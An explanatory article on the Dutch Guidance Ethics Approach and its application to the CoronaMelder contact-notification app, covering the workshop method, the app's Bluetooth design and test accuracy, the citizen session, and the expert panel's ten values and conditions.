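# Guidance ethics and the Dutch coronavirus app CoronaMelder

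## What is guidance ethics, and what app was it applied to?

CoronaMelder was the Dutch government's smartphone app for warning people who had been near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19. In the summer of 2020, while the app was still in testing, the Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport (VWS) added an ethical trial led by Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente. Six professors, chaired by Verbeek, analysed the app and reported on 14 July. On 14 August, citizens discussed it in a workshop that, unlike the professors' analysis, used the Guidance Ethics Approach, a method Verbeek had helped to develop.

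### Asking how

The Guidance Ethics Approach (*Aanpak Begeleidingsethiek*) is a workshop method in which people involved with a concrete technology work out how to use it responsibly. It comes from ECP, the Dutch Platform for the Information Society, where government, business, civil society and science meet. According to ECP's *Begeleidingsethiek* (2020), a flyer for prospective users, people kept asking how to apply technology responsibly and wanted a more active kind of ethics than naming values and drawing up frameworks. A working group led by Verbeek and ECP's Daniël Tijink developed the method, with members from ministries, the national police, care institutions, four universities and companies including IBM, Microsoft and Facebook. Facebook contributed its news feed as a practice case. The handbook *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* (Verbeek and Tijink, 2019) describes the resulting method.

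Guidance ethics is based on technological mediation, Verbeek's view that technologies are not neutral tools because they help shape how people perceive, act and judge. Verbeek and Tijink point out, for example, that values such as reachability and attention meant something different when the mobile phone was new than they do today. The phone made people easier to reach, which changed what they expect of one another. People's understanding of privacy also shifts as devices move the border between private and public life.

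If technologies alter the standards by which people judge them, ethicists have no fixed standard for judging a new technology from the outside. Verbeek and Tijink therefore reject what they call the standard model of ethical assessment, in which a normative theory settles whether a technology is acceptable. Their central question is "how?", meaning under what conditions a technology can take a responsible place in society. According to the English summary, ECP's *Guidance ethics approach*, society guides the technology in its roles and also needs guidance in dealing with it.

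The handbook's example of a feeding robot, which brings food to the mouth of a disabled person who cannot eat unaided, shows the difference. Verbeek and Tijink would ask whether the values that matter in care can be the starting point for designing and using the robot, rather than whether it is right to hand the care of vulnerable people to machines. They argue that a yes-or-no debate tends to end before anyone has looked at what could be changed, and that it often leaves out the interests of particular groups. In a debate about the loss of human contact, for example, people can easily overlook how a client benefits from being able to eat alone again, at their own pace and in private.

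Verbeek and Tijink write that "not" is also an answer to the "how" question, and that it is better not to use a technology that proves incompatible with people's values. They expect this to be unusual, and they think ethics can seldom stop a technological development. A course text on FutureLearn, an online teaching platform, similarly calls the approach "positive ethics" because it focuses first on the conditions for what people do want, which need not lead to a favourable verdict. It is unclear whether a workshop set up to answer "how" would ever conclude "not".

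### The workshop

A workshop has three phases: the case, the dialogue and the action options. The handbook describes each in general terms. *Handleiding om te komen tot concrete handelingsopties voor techniek, processen en gedrag* (Tijink and de Jongste, 2022) turns them into a four-hour programme with a timetable. This manual came out after the citizen session on CoronaMelder, so its timings describe the standard format and may not match that afternoon's session. However, it reworks a manual on AI in health care that ECP wrote in 2020 with VWS, the ministry that was building the app.

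In the first phase, an expert presents the case, which must be a concrete technology in a concrete setting. In the handbook's example, "robotics" is too general and one brand of robot with a serial number is too specific, while "feeding robots in an institution for disabled people" gives a group something to discuss. The expert has about 25 minutes to explain the current situation, the problem and the proposed solution, and should not give an opinion. Participants may ask questions but do not yet debate. Verbeek and Tijink want this phase because, in their experience, many arguments about technology concern an image of it rather than how it works.

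The dialogue comes next and takes a little over an hour. The group first lists the actors, meaning everyone the technology affects, including people who never chose to use it, just as cars affect pedestrians. It then lists good and bad effects, both direct and indirect, on individuals, organisations and society. At first, nobody judges how likely or desirable an effect is. Tijink and de Jongste recommend five minutes of silent writing, after which each person names one effect in turn, so that everyone gets equal speaking time.

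Values come last because most people can say what they think an app or a robot will do to them, but far fewer have a worked-out position on autonomy. A co-moderator derives the values from the effects. If somebody fears that "they will know everything about me", the value at stake is privacy. The group corrects the list and picks the three values it finds most relevant, for instance by putting stickers on a sheet. If the organisation already has an official set of values, the moderator doesn't show it until the participants have named their own, to avoid steering them.

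In the third phase, the participants split into groups of about five and look for action options, which are concrete steps that serve the chosen values. One group works on the technology (ethics by design), another on its surroundings (ethics in context) and another on how people use it (ethics in use). For cars, airbags are part of the design, pavements and traffic law are part of the surroundings, and driving lessons concern use.

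One example in the handbook is an AI application that the university hospital in Utrecht had developed to estimate the risk of aggression by patients on a psychiatric ward, where staff filed hundreds of reports of aggression a year. The application converts anonymised clinical texts, such as intake and incident reports, into a mathematical form and calculates the chance of aggression within a set period, such as thirty days. In tests it predicted aggression slightly better than the questionnaires in use and considerably better than the subjective judgement of staff. With a good estimate, staff and patient could choose a measure together, such as medication, more exercise or having a relative stay the night.

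One fear was that psychiatrists would come to trust the software blindly. In the design option that Verbeek and Tijink record, the system shows its estimate only after the psychiatrist has entered their own. For the surroundings, they list a "red button", a contact point through which a patient or someone close to them can have the estimate set aside if they believe it is plainly wrong. The ward then goes back to its old way of working. The options for use are that staff learn to explain the system much as they would explain an MRI scan, and that patients know that AI is involved and that they can ask for a second opinion. These options are specific enough to carry out, but all of them are for a hospital that has decided to use the system. The closest option to a refusal is an agreement with patient, family and colleagues about when to use the AI, possibly with the choice to do without it.

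The manual calls for four groups of participants: professionals and other staff; citizens, clients and patients; managers and policymakers; and IT people. The handbook sets the total at 10 to 30, with at most 15 in one conversation, and favours people who have the power to act on the results. It warns that participants readily assign action options to someone absent. To counter this, the programme includes a "sponsor", usually a director or board member of the organisation concerned, who opens the meeting and at the end tells participants what will happen with the results.

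The organisation receives a report, which is public unless there is a reason for secrecy. The manual also advises writing a working document that turns the options into planned activities. These activities need the management's approval, but the method does not oblige the management to give it.

### How CoronaMelder worked

The app supplemented contact tracing by the GGD, the Dutch regional public health services. GGD employees could only trace people whom a patient remembered and could name, while an app could also reach strangers, such as fellow train passengers. Ministerie van VWS's *Infectieziektenbestrijding* (2020), the health minister's letter to parliament of 16 July, explains the mechanism, and the expert panel's report adds some details.

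Every 15 minutes the app generated a new random code and sent it out over Bluetooth, the short-range radio link that phones also use for headsets. Nearby phones with the app stored the code, along with the duration of the contact and a rough measure of distance. The app did not record where the contact took place. It relied on software that Apple and Google had built into their operating systems for this purpose. According to a factsheet from Ministerie van VWS, the main reason was that no other solution kept working while a phone was on standby in a pocket or bag.

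A contact counted as risky after about 15 minutes within roughly 1.5 metres, according to the expert panel's report, *Ethische analyse van de COVID-19 notificatie-app* (Verbeek, Brey and colleagues, 2020). The app estimated distance from the loss of Bluetooth signal strength, which walls and bodies also affect. In a test in the town of Vught on 8 June, it gave warnings for 73% of risky contacts and false alarms for 27% of harmless ones. When most encounters are harmless, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. With 100 risky and 900 harmless encounters, for example, these rates would produce 73 correct warnings and 243 false ones. The ministry judged the technique reliable enough, and compared it with ordinary contact tracing, in which the GGD may telephone everyone who was in a restaurant, including guests who sat far from the patient.

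When a user tested positive, the GGD asked whether they had the app and were willing to warn others. If so, the user read out a code from the screen over the telephone to a GGD employee, who typed it into a web portal, according to a Q&A by the Ministerie van VWS. This validation code, the "GGD key", prevented pranks and mistakes by allowing only people with a confirmed infection to set off warnings. With the user's consent, the phone then uploaded the codes it had sent out over the previous 14 days to a central server.

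Several times a day, each phone fetched the list of codes from infected users and compared it with the codes it had stored. Because the matching took place on the phones, no central register of who had met whom was needed. If there was a match and the contact had been long and close enough, the phone's owner saw a notification with the day of the contact and advice on what to do, but no name. Phones and server both deleted the codes after 14 days.

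Users could pause the app, remove it, or delete a notification once they had read it. Verbeek and colleagues explain that the delete function was meant to stop anyone from using the app as a "corona passport", since people who could always delete a warning could not use the app to prove that they were free of risk. In the handbook's terms, this is ethics by design, and the builders had included the function before the citizens met.

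### The April test and the restart

The government's first attempt at an app had gone badly. On 6 April 2020 the Outbreak Management Team, the experts who advised the cabinet on the epidemic, recommended looking into mobile apps to support contact tracing, preferably using techniques that protected users' privacy. The next day the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced that he was exploring them. Ministerie van VWS's *Tijdlijn* (2021), the ministry's own reconstruction, says he also meant to examine whether use would have to be compulsory. Two days later officials were working towards voluntary use by at least 60% of the population.

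Developers sent in more than 700 proposals within about a week, and by 17 April the ministry had seven candidates. According to a chronology by Waag, an Amsterdam research institute for technology and society, an eighth withdrew when invited, citing many of the objections experts had already raised. Over the weekend of 18 and 19 April, the seven teams presented and improved their apps in a public test, the "appathon", while experts and thousands of viewers followed online and asked questions.

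None of the seven passed. DutchNews' *Major data leak found in one of seven potential coronavirus apps* (2020) reported that the source code of one, Covid19 Alert, contained old files that led to the names, addresses and passwords of some 200 users of another app. In a later briefing to parliament, Roozendaal (2020) summarized the formal findings for the ministry. Experts advised that no app was ready for introduction, the consultancy KPMG found none secure enough to use, and the state's lawyers could not establish that any proposal fully met the privacy requirements.

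The teams were only partly to blame. The Dutch data protection authority said that it could not assess the apps because they were not worked out well enough, and that the ministry had not made its conditions clear enough. The GGD was still refining its own requirements during those same days. On 13 April, sixty academics had warned the cabinet that such apps would set a precedent for invasive technology after the crisis, and had asked it to consider carefully whether they were needed. *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, reports that civil society organisations criticised the whole process and that the appathon was widely seen as a failure. Verbeek's expert panel considered the approach too narrow because it focused on a tool when the social, legal and democratic setting needed as much attention.

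On 21 April de Jonge decided not to commission any of the seven. Instead, the ministry would assemble its own team, from inside and outside government, and build an app as open-source software, meaning anyone could read the code and propose changes. It published a programme of requirements on 19 May and the first source code ten days later. The government had once tied the app's success to use by 60% of citizens, but now presented it as a support for the GGD that would help somewhat even with fewer users.

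By mid-July the new app had been through the Bluetooth trial in Vught, a laboratory test with about 50 users, and a first field test with about 1,500 people in the Twente region. In his letter of 16 July, De Jonge announced that the app would launch nationally on 1 September if the remaining checks raised no obstacle. It reached the app stores on 17 August, three days after the citizen session, but at first only people in the test regions could report an infection through it.

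## How was the ethical trial run, and what did the citizens do?

ECP first offered its method to the health ministry in April 2020, when the plan was still to choose from apps developers had submitted. The ministry later released the offer, *Voorstel gebruik Aanpak begeleidingsethiek bij introductie van corona-apps*, under the Dutch open-government law. It is undated but refers to the developers' deadline of 14 April as past. Its authors, whose names the ministry blacked out, came from ECP, the University of Twente and the 4TU Center for Ethics and Technology, a joint centre of the Dutch technical universities.

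They proposed several "ethics tables", workshops on different kinds of app with different participants, including experts, administrators, politicians, patients and care workers. They wrote that they could start soon because they had held their first online workshop the week before and it had gone well. They explained that a ministry with plenty of experts might still want such meetings because, in their experience, experts had already thought of a great deal but always came away with a few new suggestions. They added that discussions tended to focus on the technology and neglect its surroundings and users, which administrators, marketing people and "ordinary" people often understood better than designers did. Experts had also considered many ethical objections without telling anyone.

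### Two designs on paper

An appendix applies the method's three phases to two designs. The first was PEPP-PT (Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing), a European initiative for a privacy-friendly app. As ECP described it, the app creates an encrypted identifier for each phone and stores nothing about the user or the location. When two phones have been near each other in a way that could spread the virus, they exchange identifiers over Bluetooth. A user who falls ill reports this through the app to a central body, which sends back a PIN. With the PIN, the user can upload the identifiers of the phones they have been near to a central database. Every phone regularly checks whether its own identifier is in the database. If it is, the owner learns of the risk and decides whether to get tested, keep more distance or stay at home.

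The design is decentralised in that each phone does its own checking, although the database is central. CoronaMelder later worked in much the same way, except that infected users uploaded their own phones' codes and needed a positive test first, whereas symptoms were enough in the PEPP-PT example.

For the second phase, the authors listed effects and values. They hoped that people who were infected but had no symptoms would quarantine or get tested sooner, which would give everyone more freedom of movement. They feared a false sense of security, since users might assume they were healthy if they got no warning. The values were privacy, because nobody learns whom a user has met or where, and autonomy, because the user decides what to do after a warning. The authors also noted under "values" that the government would get no overview of clusters of infection, though this is a consequence of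 the design rather than a value.

By the time they reached the action options, there was little left to choose, because the design already settled most of what their entries describe. The state has no part in warning people, and officials who want to intervene in a particular place need other data. Because the app collects no locations, nobody can use it to label a district as a source of infection. The authors valued this because people in such districts often live close together and receive poor care. The main open questions were how to reduce false warnings, whether users would give their data to researchers, and how clear the app's explanations were to people who had to report their own illness. The authors also noted that, according to the builders, small changes would allow the app to trace people. The privacy of this design therefore depends partly on rules that prevent those changes.

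The second example was a tracing app with central storage. On installation, the app sends an identifier and personal details to a central register. These details could be just a telephone number, but also a name and address, or even the name of the user's doctor. Phones exchange identifiers when they have been close together, for instance for ten minutes, and delete them after 14 days. When a user reports symptoms or a diagnosis, the phone uploads all the identifiers it has collected. Whoever runs the register can then look up the people those identifiers belong to and text them, or pass their details to the GGD.

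Almost everything about this design was still open, and the authors wrote many of the options as questions or alternatives. They asked how much personal information the register should hold and which groups should have access to it. The app could show users that they had been near an infected person, and perhaps also who it was and where they had met. Many options were labelled with the value at stake, such as "a lot of health" for a message to the GGD and "a lot of privacy" for a text message to the people concerned. These labels show the trade-off but don't help in deciding how much privacy to give up for how much health. The list also covers whether the government could make the app compulsory and whether it could oblige people to carry their phones outdoors. Both questions are marked "autonomy" and "health" but left unanswered.

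The two examples show that the choice of where to store data also determines who has to act. With PEPP-PT, users must report their illness and respond to warnings themselves, and if too few do, the government can do little more than inform them and appeal to them. With a central register, the GGD can approach people who would have ignored a warning on their phone, but users must trust the state to limit how it uses their details. In July, the expert panel raised the same issue about CoronaMelder. Verbeek and colleagues observed that a voluntary, decentralised app with strong privacy protection limits the government's ability to direct the response and shifts some responsibility to citizens, and asked whether citizens were properly informed of this.

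The examples also suggest that workshop participants have the most to decide before the builders choose an architecture. In April both designs were still possible, but the citizens who met in August discussed one nearly finished app.

ECP presented the examples only as a first impression and wrote that the method's real strength lay in bringing the right people together to discuss the right technology. The authors had filled in everyone's concerns themselves. Their lists of actors include the GGD, patients and relatives, but leave out employers, who might require staff to install the app or show their warnings. The expert panel later gave that danger considerable attention.

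### The commission

Verbeek had assessed the ethics of the proposed apps at the April appathon. According to *The corona tracking app as an aid, not as a miracle cure*, an article on a regional website, he concluded that none of the apps could meet all ethical and social requirements, but thought such apps could be useful under certain conditions.

The ethical assessment of the app grew out of its user tests. The ministry commissioned the University of Twente to run a laboratory test and to help with the field test and a test with the GGD. The laboratory test was meant to establish whether the app was user-friendly and acceptable to various groups. Verbeek and colleagues explain that an ethical trial was added to serve that aim, in consultation with the Taskforce Gedragswetenschappen, a group of behavioural scientists, including Verbeek, who advised the ministry. The trial therefore started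 from user acceptance, although the expert panel also considered whether the app was necessary.

The laboratory test was a usability study. Bente, van ’t Klooster and colleagues (2020) write in *Eindrapportage Ministerie VWS Gebruikerstesten Corona Notificatie app (Regio Twente)* that it was meant to find out how easy the app was to use, whether the technology was applicable and whether people understood what the app was for. Forty-eight participants thought aloud as they worked through scenarios such as receiving a warning. They included older people, young people and shopkeepers, and varied in education, income and cultural background.

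The trial had two parts because the organisers wanted different things from experts and citizens. The University of Twente's June announcement, *New corona notification app being tested in Twente*, explains that the experts would assess the app partly by World Health Organization guidelines. A broad group of people affected by the app would then raise ethical and social concerns, such as privacy and accessibility, and turn them into recommendations for its design, its place in society and its use. A footnote to the April proposal had already described this division of work. The 4TU centre had separately offered the ministry academic guidance, and ECP called the two offers complementary because scholars could examine the values in more depth, while the workshop would translate ethical reflection into practical measures.

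The expert panel consisted of Verbeek, ethicist Philip Brey, technology-assessment scholar Rinie van Est, e-health professor Lisette van Gemert, and law professors Michiel Heldeweg and Lokke Moerel. Van Gemert also led the user tests. The panel first met on 26 June in the University of Twente's DesignLab, where Ivo Jansch of the building team explained the technology.

In June, the University of Twente still expected to complete the whole ethical test and work its results into the prototype before the field test began. But the field test ran from 8 to 13 July, the experts reported the day after it ended, and the citizens met a month later. Two official documents give the impression that the citizens had met before the minister announced his plan to launch the app. In its letter to parliament of 16 July, the Ministerie van VWS described both parts of the trial in the past tense, even though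 the panel's report, which came with the letter, gave 14 August as the date of the citizen session. Roozendaal's timeline for members of parliament, dated 31 August, lists the ethical trial as part of the laboratory test of 1 to 7 July.

### The citizen session

Most of what is known about the session comes from two short University of Twente news items. *Ethical test*, published the week before the session, describes a panel of local people that included restaurant owners, physiotherapists, police officers, medical professionals, managers and citizens "without any specific profession". *Ethical test notification app CoronaMelder*, published on the day, mentions health-care workers, representatives of the restaurant industry and older people. Neither gives the number of participants or explains how the organisers found them.

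In July, Verbeek and colleagues had planned a slightly different mix that also included people from schools, gyms, supermarkets and public transport. All three lists give only examples, so some of these people may have attended. None of the lists includes the GGD's contact tracers, who would have to ask infected users for their codes and deal with worried callers, though the "medical professionals" may have included some. The university called the participants a reflection of society, but without numbers or a selection method there is no basis for treating their views as those of the Dutch public. The method can produce useful suggestions without a representative sample, but it needs people who can see different consequences of the app, as a restaurant owner and a police officer probably would.

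The programme followed the method's usual order. Verbeek began with the aims of the meeting, Tijink explained the method, and Jansch described the app, as he had for the experts. The University of Twente reports that Jansch explained how the app worked and how it "proves to be privacy friendly". That wording may be the university's own, but it seems to conflict with the rule that the presenter should not give an opinion. As a member of the team that built the app, Jansch knew it better than almost anyone, but he also had an obvious interest in its success.

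The user tests show why the explanation mattered. According to Ministerie van VWS, some users in the field test wrongly believed that the app processed their location. In the laboratory test, participants who were reluctant at first were more positive after the app's explanation of how it worked. Such an explanation can clear up misunderstandings before a debate, as intended in the method, but it can also win people over before they have a chance to object. The university's account does not record which questions the citizens asked Jansch or whether anyone present argued against the app.

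The group then named its own values and combined them with three subjects, which the University of Twente calls technology, external aspects and behaviour. These correspond to the method's three kinds of action option. Verbeek had said beforehand that many of the ethical questions concerned the app's use and its place in society, not just its technical design. The laboratory test offers some support for this, since most of the participants' questions were about exactly what to do after a warning.

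It is less clear how the citizens' values related to the ten that the experts had already published. In the preview, Verbeek spoke of doing justice to "the values that were identified during the trials", which could include the experts' list. The report from the day itself refers only to values defined by the group and does not name them, so it doesn't show whether the citizens reached the same values independently or added others.

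The only substantive opinion on record came from a participant who told the meeting that in this context "societal needs come first, individual needs come second", and hoped that the solidarity people had felt at the start of the crisis would return. This goes further than the expert panel, which wanted to balance solidarity against privacy and autonomy and insisted that people remain free to refuse the app. The remark could support a stronger moral appeal to install the app, or even an obligation to do so, but the participant's view on either is unknown. Because it is a single quotation, chosen by a university that described the citizens' comments as "remarkable, but positive", it does not show that the group as a whole put society first, let alone that it approved of the app.

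The organisers promised to send the health ministry (VWS) a report with recommendations in about two weeks. Searches found neither the report nor the coverage of the session by the regional broadcaster RTV Oost and the newspaper Tubantia. On 28 August, two weeks after the meeting, the ministry sent parliament a progress letter that covered the practical test with the GGD, the security checks and the latest advice from its advisory committee, but did not mention the citizens.

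A comparable report from Enschede, where the university is based, gives an idea of what is missing from the public record on CoronaMelder. The municipality had an "income app" assessed in the same two steps, first by its ethics committee and then by citizens and professionals using guidance ethics. The second part of that report has separate chapters on the participants, the explanation of the technology, the dialogue about actors, effects and values, and the action options. For CoronaMelder, the public record contains the outline of such a meeting and one participant's opinion, but none of the action options the citizens were there to produce.

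## Which values and conditions did the expert panel set?

When the six professors met in June 2020, the government had not worked out an ethical framework for judging the app. Its programme of requirements named some legal and social conditions, such as compliance with privacy law, but Verbeek and colleagues found no statement of which public values the government was pursuing or how it would weigh them. They made their own framework and advised the government to draw one up too.

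### The panel's framework

The panel relied most on a checklist from *Ethical guidelines for COVID-19 tracing apps*, which Morley, Cowls and colleagues had just published in *Nature* (2020). Four of its sixteen questions concern whether to develop an app at all, which depends on whether it is necessary, proportionate, effective enough and temporary. The other twelve concern how to develop it, for example whether users can erase their data and whether the app could also serve as a passport for returning to work. The panel also used WHO's *Ethical considerations to guide the use of digital proximity tracking technologies* (2020), an article by Alex Dubov and Steven Shoptaw in a bioethics journal, and two reports from the Rathenau Institute, which studies the effects of technology on Dutch society. Panel member Rinie van Est had co-written both reports.

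The panel's analysis covers all sixteen of the checklist's questions in some form. The panel added three concerns: who takes part in developing the app, who bears the costs of quarantine, and how responsibility is divided between state and citizen.

Two of the panel's three starting points closely follow a paragraph in the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020), which the panel did not list as a source. The EDPB, the joint board of Europe's privacy regulators, wanted technology to "empower" individuals rather than control, stigmatise or repress them. In the panel's version, technology should enable individuals to take responsibility. The panel thus saw users as having duties to others as well as rights against the state. Its third starting point, which is not in the EDPB's paragraph, was to balance individual privacy and autonomy against solidarity.

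Morley and colleagues wanted an independent body, not the designers or the government, to review such apps. The panel came close to this, but Verbeek and Lisette van Gemert also sat on taskforces that advised the ministry about the app. The panel worked from an early version of the requirements, the public documentation, some screenshots and an explanation from a member of the building team. It had not received the data protection impact assessment, the formal study of privacy risks. The ministry sent a draft of that assessment to the Dutch data protection authority on 7 July, a week before the panel reported, according to Ministerie van VWS's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2020). The panel's favourable comments on privacy were therefore provisional, and it said it would await the official checks.

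### The ten values

The panel named ten core values and made recommendations for each. The last column of the table uses the three kinds of action option from the Guidance Ethics Approach. The panel did not use that method, so the sorting is not its own. Several values also have conditions of another kind.

| Value | Main condition | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Nobody puts pressure on people to use the app | Surroundings |
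| Effectiveness | Alerts are reliable, and the app helps the GGD and slows the virus | Technology |
| Privacy | The app handles as little data as possible and deletes it on time | Technology |
| Justice | People whom quarantine hits hardest can get financial or social help | Surroundings |
| Inclusiveness | People can use the app whatever their disability, background or digital skills | Technology |
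| Procedural justice | Those affected take part in the development, and there is time to act on criticism | Surroundings |
| Responsibility | Users help protect others, and the state does not shift its own duties onto them | Use |
| Prevention of misuse | Risk assessments cover hacking, mistakes and harassment | Surroundings |
| Civil liberties | The law ends the app after the pandemic and gives people a way to complain | Surroundings |
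| Necessity and proportionality | The benefits outweigh the burdens, and no lighter alternative works as well | Surroundings |

Six of the ten main conditions concern the app's surroundings, and its builders could do little about many of them. For example, the panel wanted the government to find out whether undocumented migrants could contact the GGD without fear of being reported. It also suggested subsidised smartphones for people on low incomes and alternative housing for people whose homes were too cramped to isolate in, such as seasonal workers.

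### Voluntary use and the moral appeal

The panel wanted people to have a real choice about using the app, which takes more than not being legally required to use it. People need a phone that can run the app and instructions they understand, and refusing must not put them at a disadvantage. The government may explain how the app helps against COVID-19, because that only makes people more aware of what is at stake. The panel objected to benefits or penalties, such as higher insurance premiums or limits on access to workplaces, football stadiums and theme parks, that serve other interests.

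Under this rule, the government may also make a moral appeal. The panel thought the government could call on citizens to use the app out of collective responsibility for fighting the pandemic, and warned against promoting it mainly as self-protection. The panel also accepted that, if use is fully voluntary, behaving responsibly is the citizen's own choice. These positions are compatible if the appeal only gives people reasons to use the app. But an appeal can lead colleagues and neighbours to press one another, and this pressure is harder to forbid than a company rule. The panel recognised that users or non-users might face stigma, but only asked the ministry to check that its risk assessments covered this.

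The panel wanted technical and legal protection against employers. The delete function already made it pointless for an employer to ask to see alerts. But an employer could still demand that staff install the app, so the panel also wanted a law against restricting people who did not use it. The ban that the Ministerie van VWS announced in July covered everyone, including insurers, schools, shops and the GGD itself. It also covered indirect pressure, so a restaurant owner could not reserve the terrace for app users or offer them a discount.

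The panel also considered a pause button necessary for real freedom, because uninstalling the app each time would be too cumbersome. Pausing could also make alerts more accurate, for instance when a shop worker served customers from behind a screen. Temporary switch-off was still on the builders' to-do list that summer, according to Ministerie van VWS's *Vragen Begeleidingscommissie*, the ministry's answers to its advisory committee. Verbeek and colleagues nevertheless described the button as already present, with a reminder to switch the app back on. PONT Data&Privacy's *Ministry investigates 'pause button' for CoronaMelder* (2020) reported that the minister was still discussing the button with Apple and Google in October, after the national launch. Computable reported that it came in a later version. Until then, users could switch off Bluetooth or leave their phones behind. One bus company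 asked its drivers to switch off Bluetooth at work because it feared unwarranted alerts. The panel's examples of pressure all concerned pressure to use the app, not to turn it off.

### Consent to warning others

The panel's advice on consent seems to contradict itself. In its general discussion, the panel says it is more responsible to ask for informed consent at each step that affects health, safety or privacy, because the app was new and much was at stake. It gives the example of asking infected users whether they want to share their codes. A page later, it recommends that the app explain this step as the way to start the warnings, rather than present it as a request for consent.

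The panel's main objection to asking users for consent was legal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, an organisation needs a legal ground for handling personal data, such as consent or a public task laid down in law. People's rights depend on which ground applies. For example, they can withdraw consent at any time, but they have no such right when the ground is a public task. The government based CoronaMelder on the GGD's public task of contact tracing. The panel feared that asking for consent would confuse users about their rights, and pointed out that privacy regulators often consider such a request misleading when users have no choice.

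That argument works well for installation, since an app that cannot exchange codes is useless. It works less well for the upload, because someone can use the app for months, test positive and then decide not to share their codes. The EDPB considered a public task the most suitable legal ground even for a voluntary app, but still required that codes reach the server only through a voluntary action by the user. The law therefore allowed the ministry to drop the word "consent", but the ministry still had to let users choose whether to upload their codes.

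The panel still wanted users to choose whether to upload, and to start the upload themselves, so that they would know when it happened and could tell friends or relatives before the alerts arrived. It also noted that Apple and Google already showed their own request for confirmation. The contradiction is smaller than it first appears, because the panel mainly objected to the use of a legal term in the wrong place.

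But the panel gave another reason under responsibility. It argued that the design should assume a user who wants to act responsibly, and that anyone who chooses to use the app will naturally want others to receive the information. This may not be true of someone who installed the app only to receive warnings. If the app presents the upload as the next step, refusing can feel like leaving a task unfinished. The wording would probably produce more warnings, but fewer users might make the deliberate choice that the panel had called more responsible. The Ministerie van VWS continued to combine the two approaches, with the GGD's public task as the legal ground and requests for consent at several moments.

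### False alerts and missed alerts

The panel wanted as few errors as possible, but thought false alerts should count more than missed ones. The Vught field test shows how hard it was to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

According to Ministerie van VWS's *Veldtest Bluetooth Validatie* (2020), the testers staged seven situations, including a classroom, a train, a cinema and a road junction. They ran each situation twice with ten participants, who carried different types of phones in their hands, bags and pockets. The testers decided in advance which contacts should lead to an alert and compared those decisions with the phones' measurements.

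The proposed rule scored each contact for signal strength and duration, then multiplied the two scores. A strong signal scored 4, a moderate one 2 and a weak one 1. A contact of more than 15 minutes scored 4, one of 10 to 15 minutes scored 2, and a shorter one scored 1. A result of 8 or more triggered an alert. A moderate signal therefore led to an alert only after 15 minutes (2 × 4), and a strong one after 10 (4 × 2). A weak signal could not trigger an alert, however long the contact lasted.

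The test produced 1,229 cases. Of the 252 that required an alert, 183 led to one, a sensitivity of 73%. Of the 977 that did not require an alert, 717 led to none, a specificity of 73%. Of the 443 alerts in total, 41% were correct.

That 41% depends on the share of contacts that are high-risk, which was about a fifth in the test. If 100 of 1,000 encounters with infected people are high-risk, as in the earlier example, about 23% of alerts are correct. If 20 are high-risk, about 5% are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of encounters with infected people that are high-risk, the share of correct alerts is 0.73*p* / (0.73*p* + 0.27(1 − *p*)).

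These figures concern risky contact, not infection, so someone who receives a correct alert may well not have caught the virus. A false alert means that the person was not within 1.5 metres of the infected person but had spent more than 10 minutes within 10 to 12 metres of them. In its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2020), the Dutch government told parliament that people who received false alerts had usually been within 3 metres.

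The Ministerie van VWS also estimated what other settings would do. Under the same assumption of 100 high-risk encounters in 1,000, its estimates give the following results:

| Setting | Correct alerts | Missed alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed (73% sensitivity, 73% specificity) | 73 | 27 | 243 | 23% |
| More sensitive (80%, 32%) | 80 | 20 | 612 | 12% |
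| Stricter (20%, 85%) | 20 | 80 | 135 | 13% |

The stricter setting cuts false alerts by almost half but misses most of the risky contacts, and the alerts that remain are less likely to be correct. The Ministerie van VWS called the choice a balance between two evils. Germany had chosen a stricter setting, which, based on the Vught measurements, would have greatly reduced false alerts but missed more risky contacts. Switzerland's setting would have produced almost no alerts. The ministry could still adjust the Dutch setting after launch.

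The panel gave false alerts more weight because they can send people into quarantine unnecessarily, and too many of them would make people give up on the app. Missed alerts seemed more acceptable because people without the app receive no alerts either. But a user who isn't alerted may unknowingly infect others. The panel also noted that the absence of a warning can lead people to underestimate symptoms and take risks, which may leave them worse off than without the app.

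Taken literally, the panel's view that a false alert is worse than a missed one would count against having the app at all. Compared with having no app, the proposed setting adds 73 correct alerts and 243 false ones. False alerts also outnumber correct ones, by 260 to 183, with the mix of contacts in the Vught test. The panel cannot have meant to reject the app, since it supported introducing it under conditions. It probably meant that the builders should be especially careful to avoid false alerts, but it did not say how many missed contacts would be acceptable to achieve that.

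The panel said that how accurate the app needs to be depends on how serious the epidemic is and how quickly people can get tested after an alert, because a fast test shortens an unnecessary quarantine. In July, the ministry was still investigating whether people without symptoms could get a test. According to the Ministerie van VWS, its advisory committee considered such testing crucial and suggested postponing the launch if necessary. The panel also observed that quarantine after a false alert can hurt a self-employed worker far more than an employee. It proposed financial support or a different balance between false and missed alerts if some groups bore too much of the burden.

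### The date of first symptoms

Another way to avoid unnecessary alerts was to record when an infected user first had symptoms. The app could then warn only contacts from two days before that date onwards. For infected people without symptoms, the ministry planned to use the test date instead. The Vught test did not account for infectiousness, so its accuracy figures do not include any gain from this step.

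The date is information about a patient's health, and the panel asked the ministry to investigate whether the GGD could record it in a privacy-friendly way. If it could, Verbeek and colleagues thought the collective interest in slowing the virus should outweigh keeping the date private. They considered the impact on the patient fairly small, while leaving out the date would make the app less accurate.

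The panel rarely ranked a collective interest directly above an individual one, but it did so for recording the date symptoms began. Recording the date also protects other individuals from pointless quarantine, so the case for it is stronger than a contrast between collective and individual interests suggests. Patients had to give up little, because the GGD already asked about symptoms in its interview after a positive test.

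### Human judgement and automatic alerts

Under privacy, the panel wrote that alerts should not be fully automatic. It wanted people at the health authorities to assess the risk before alerts went out. In the same section, it praised the app for matching codes on the user's own phone instead of in a central database. It is hard to see how the app could do both. The phone calculates the risk, and the GGD does not know whose phones will show an alert, so no official can assess individual contacts beforehand.

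The panel favoured matching on the phone because the server then holds no data that can be traced to individual citizens. It gave no separate reason for human involvement, but the EDPB had made a similar demand. The EDPB wanted qualified people to supervise the algorithms to limit errors, and a human to be available when users asked for advice. Trained staff can recognise that a cashier behind a screen ran little risk, while an app cannot.

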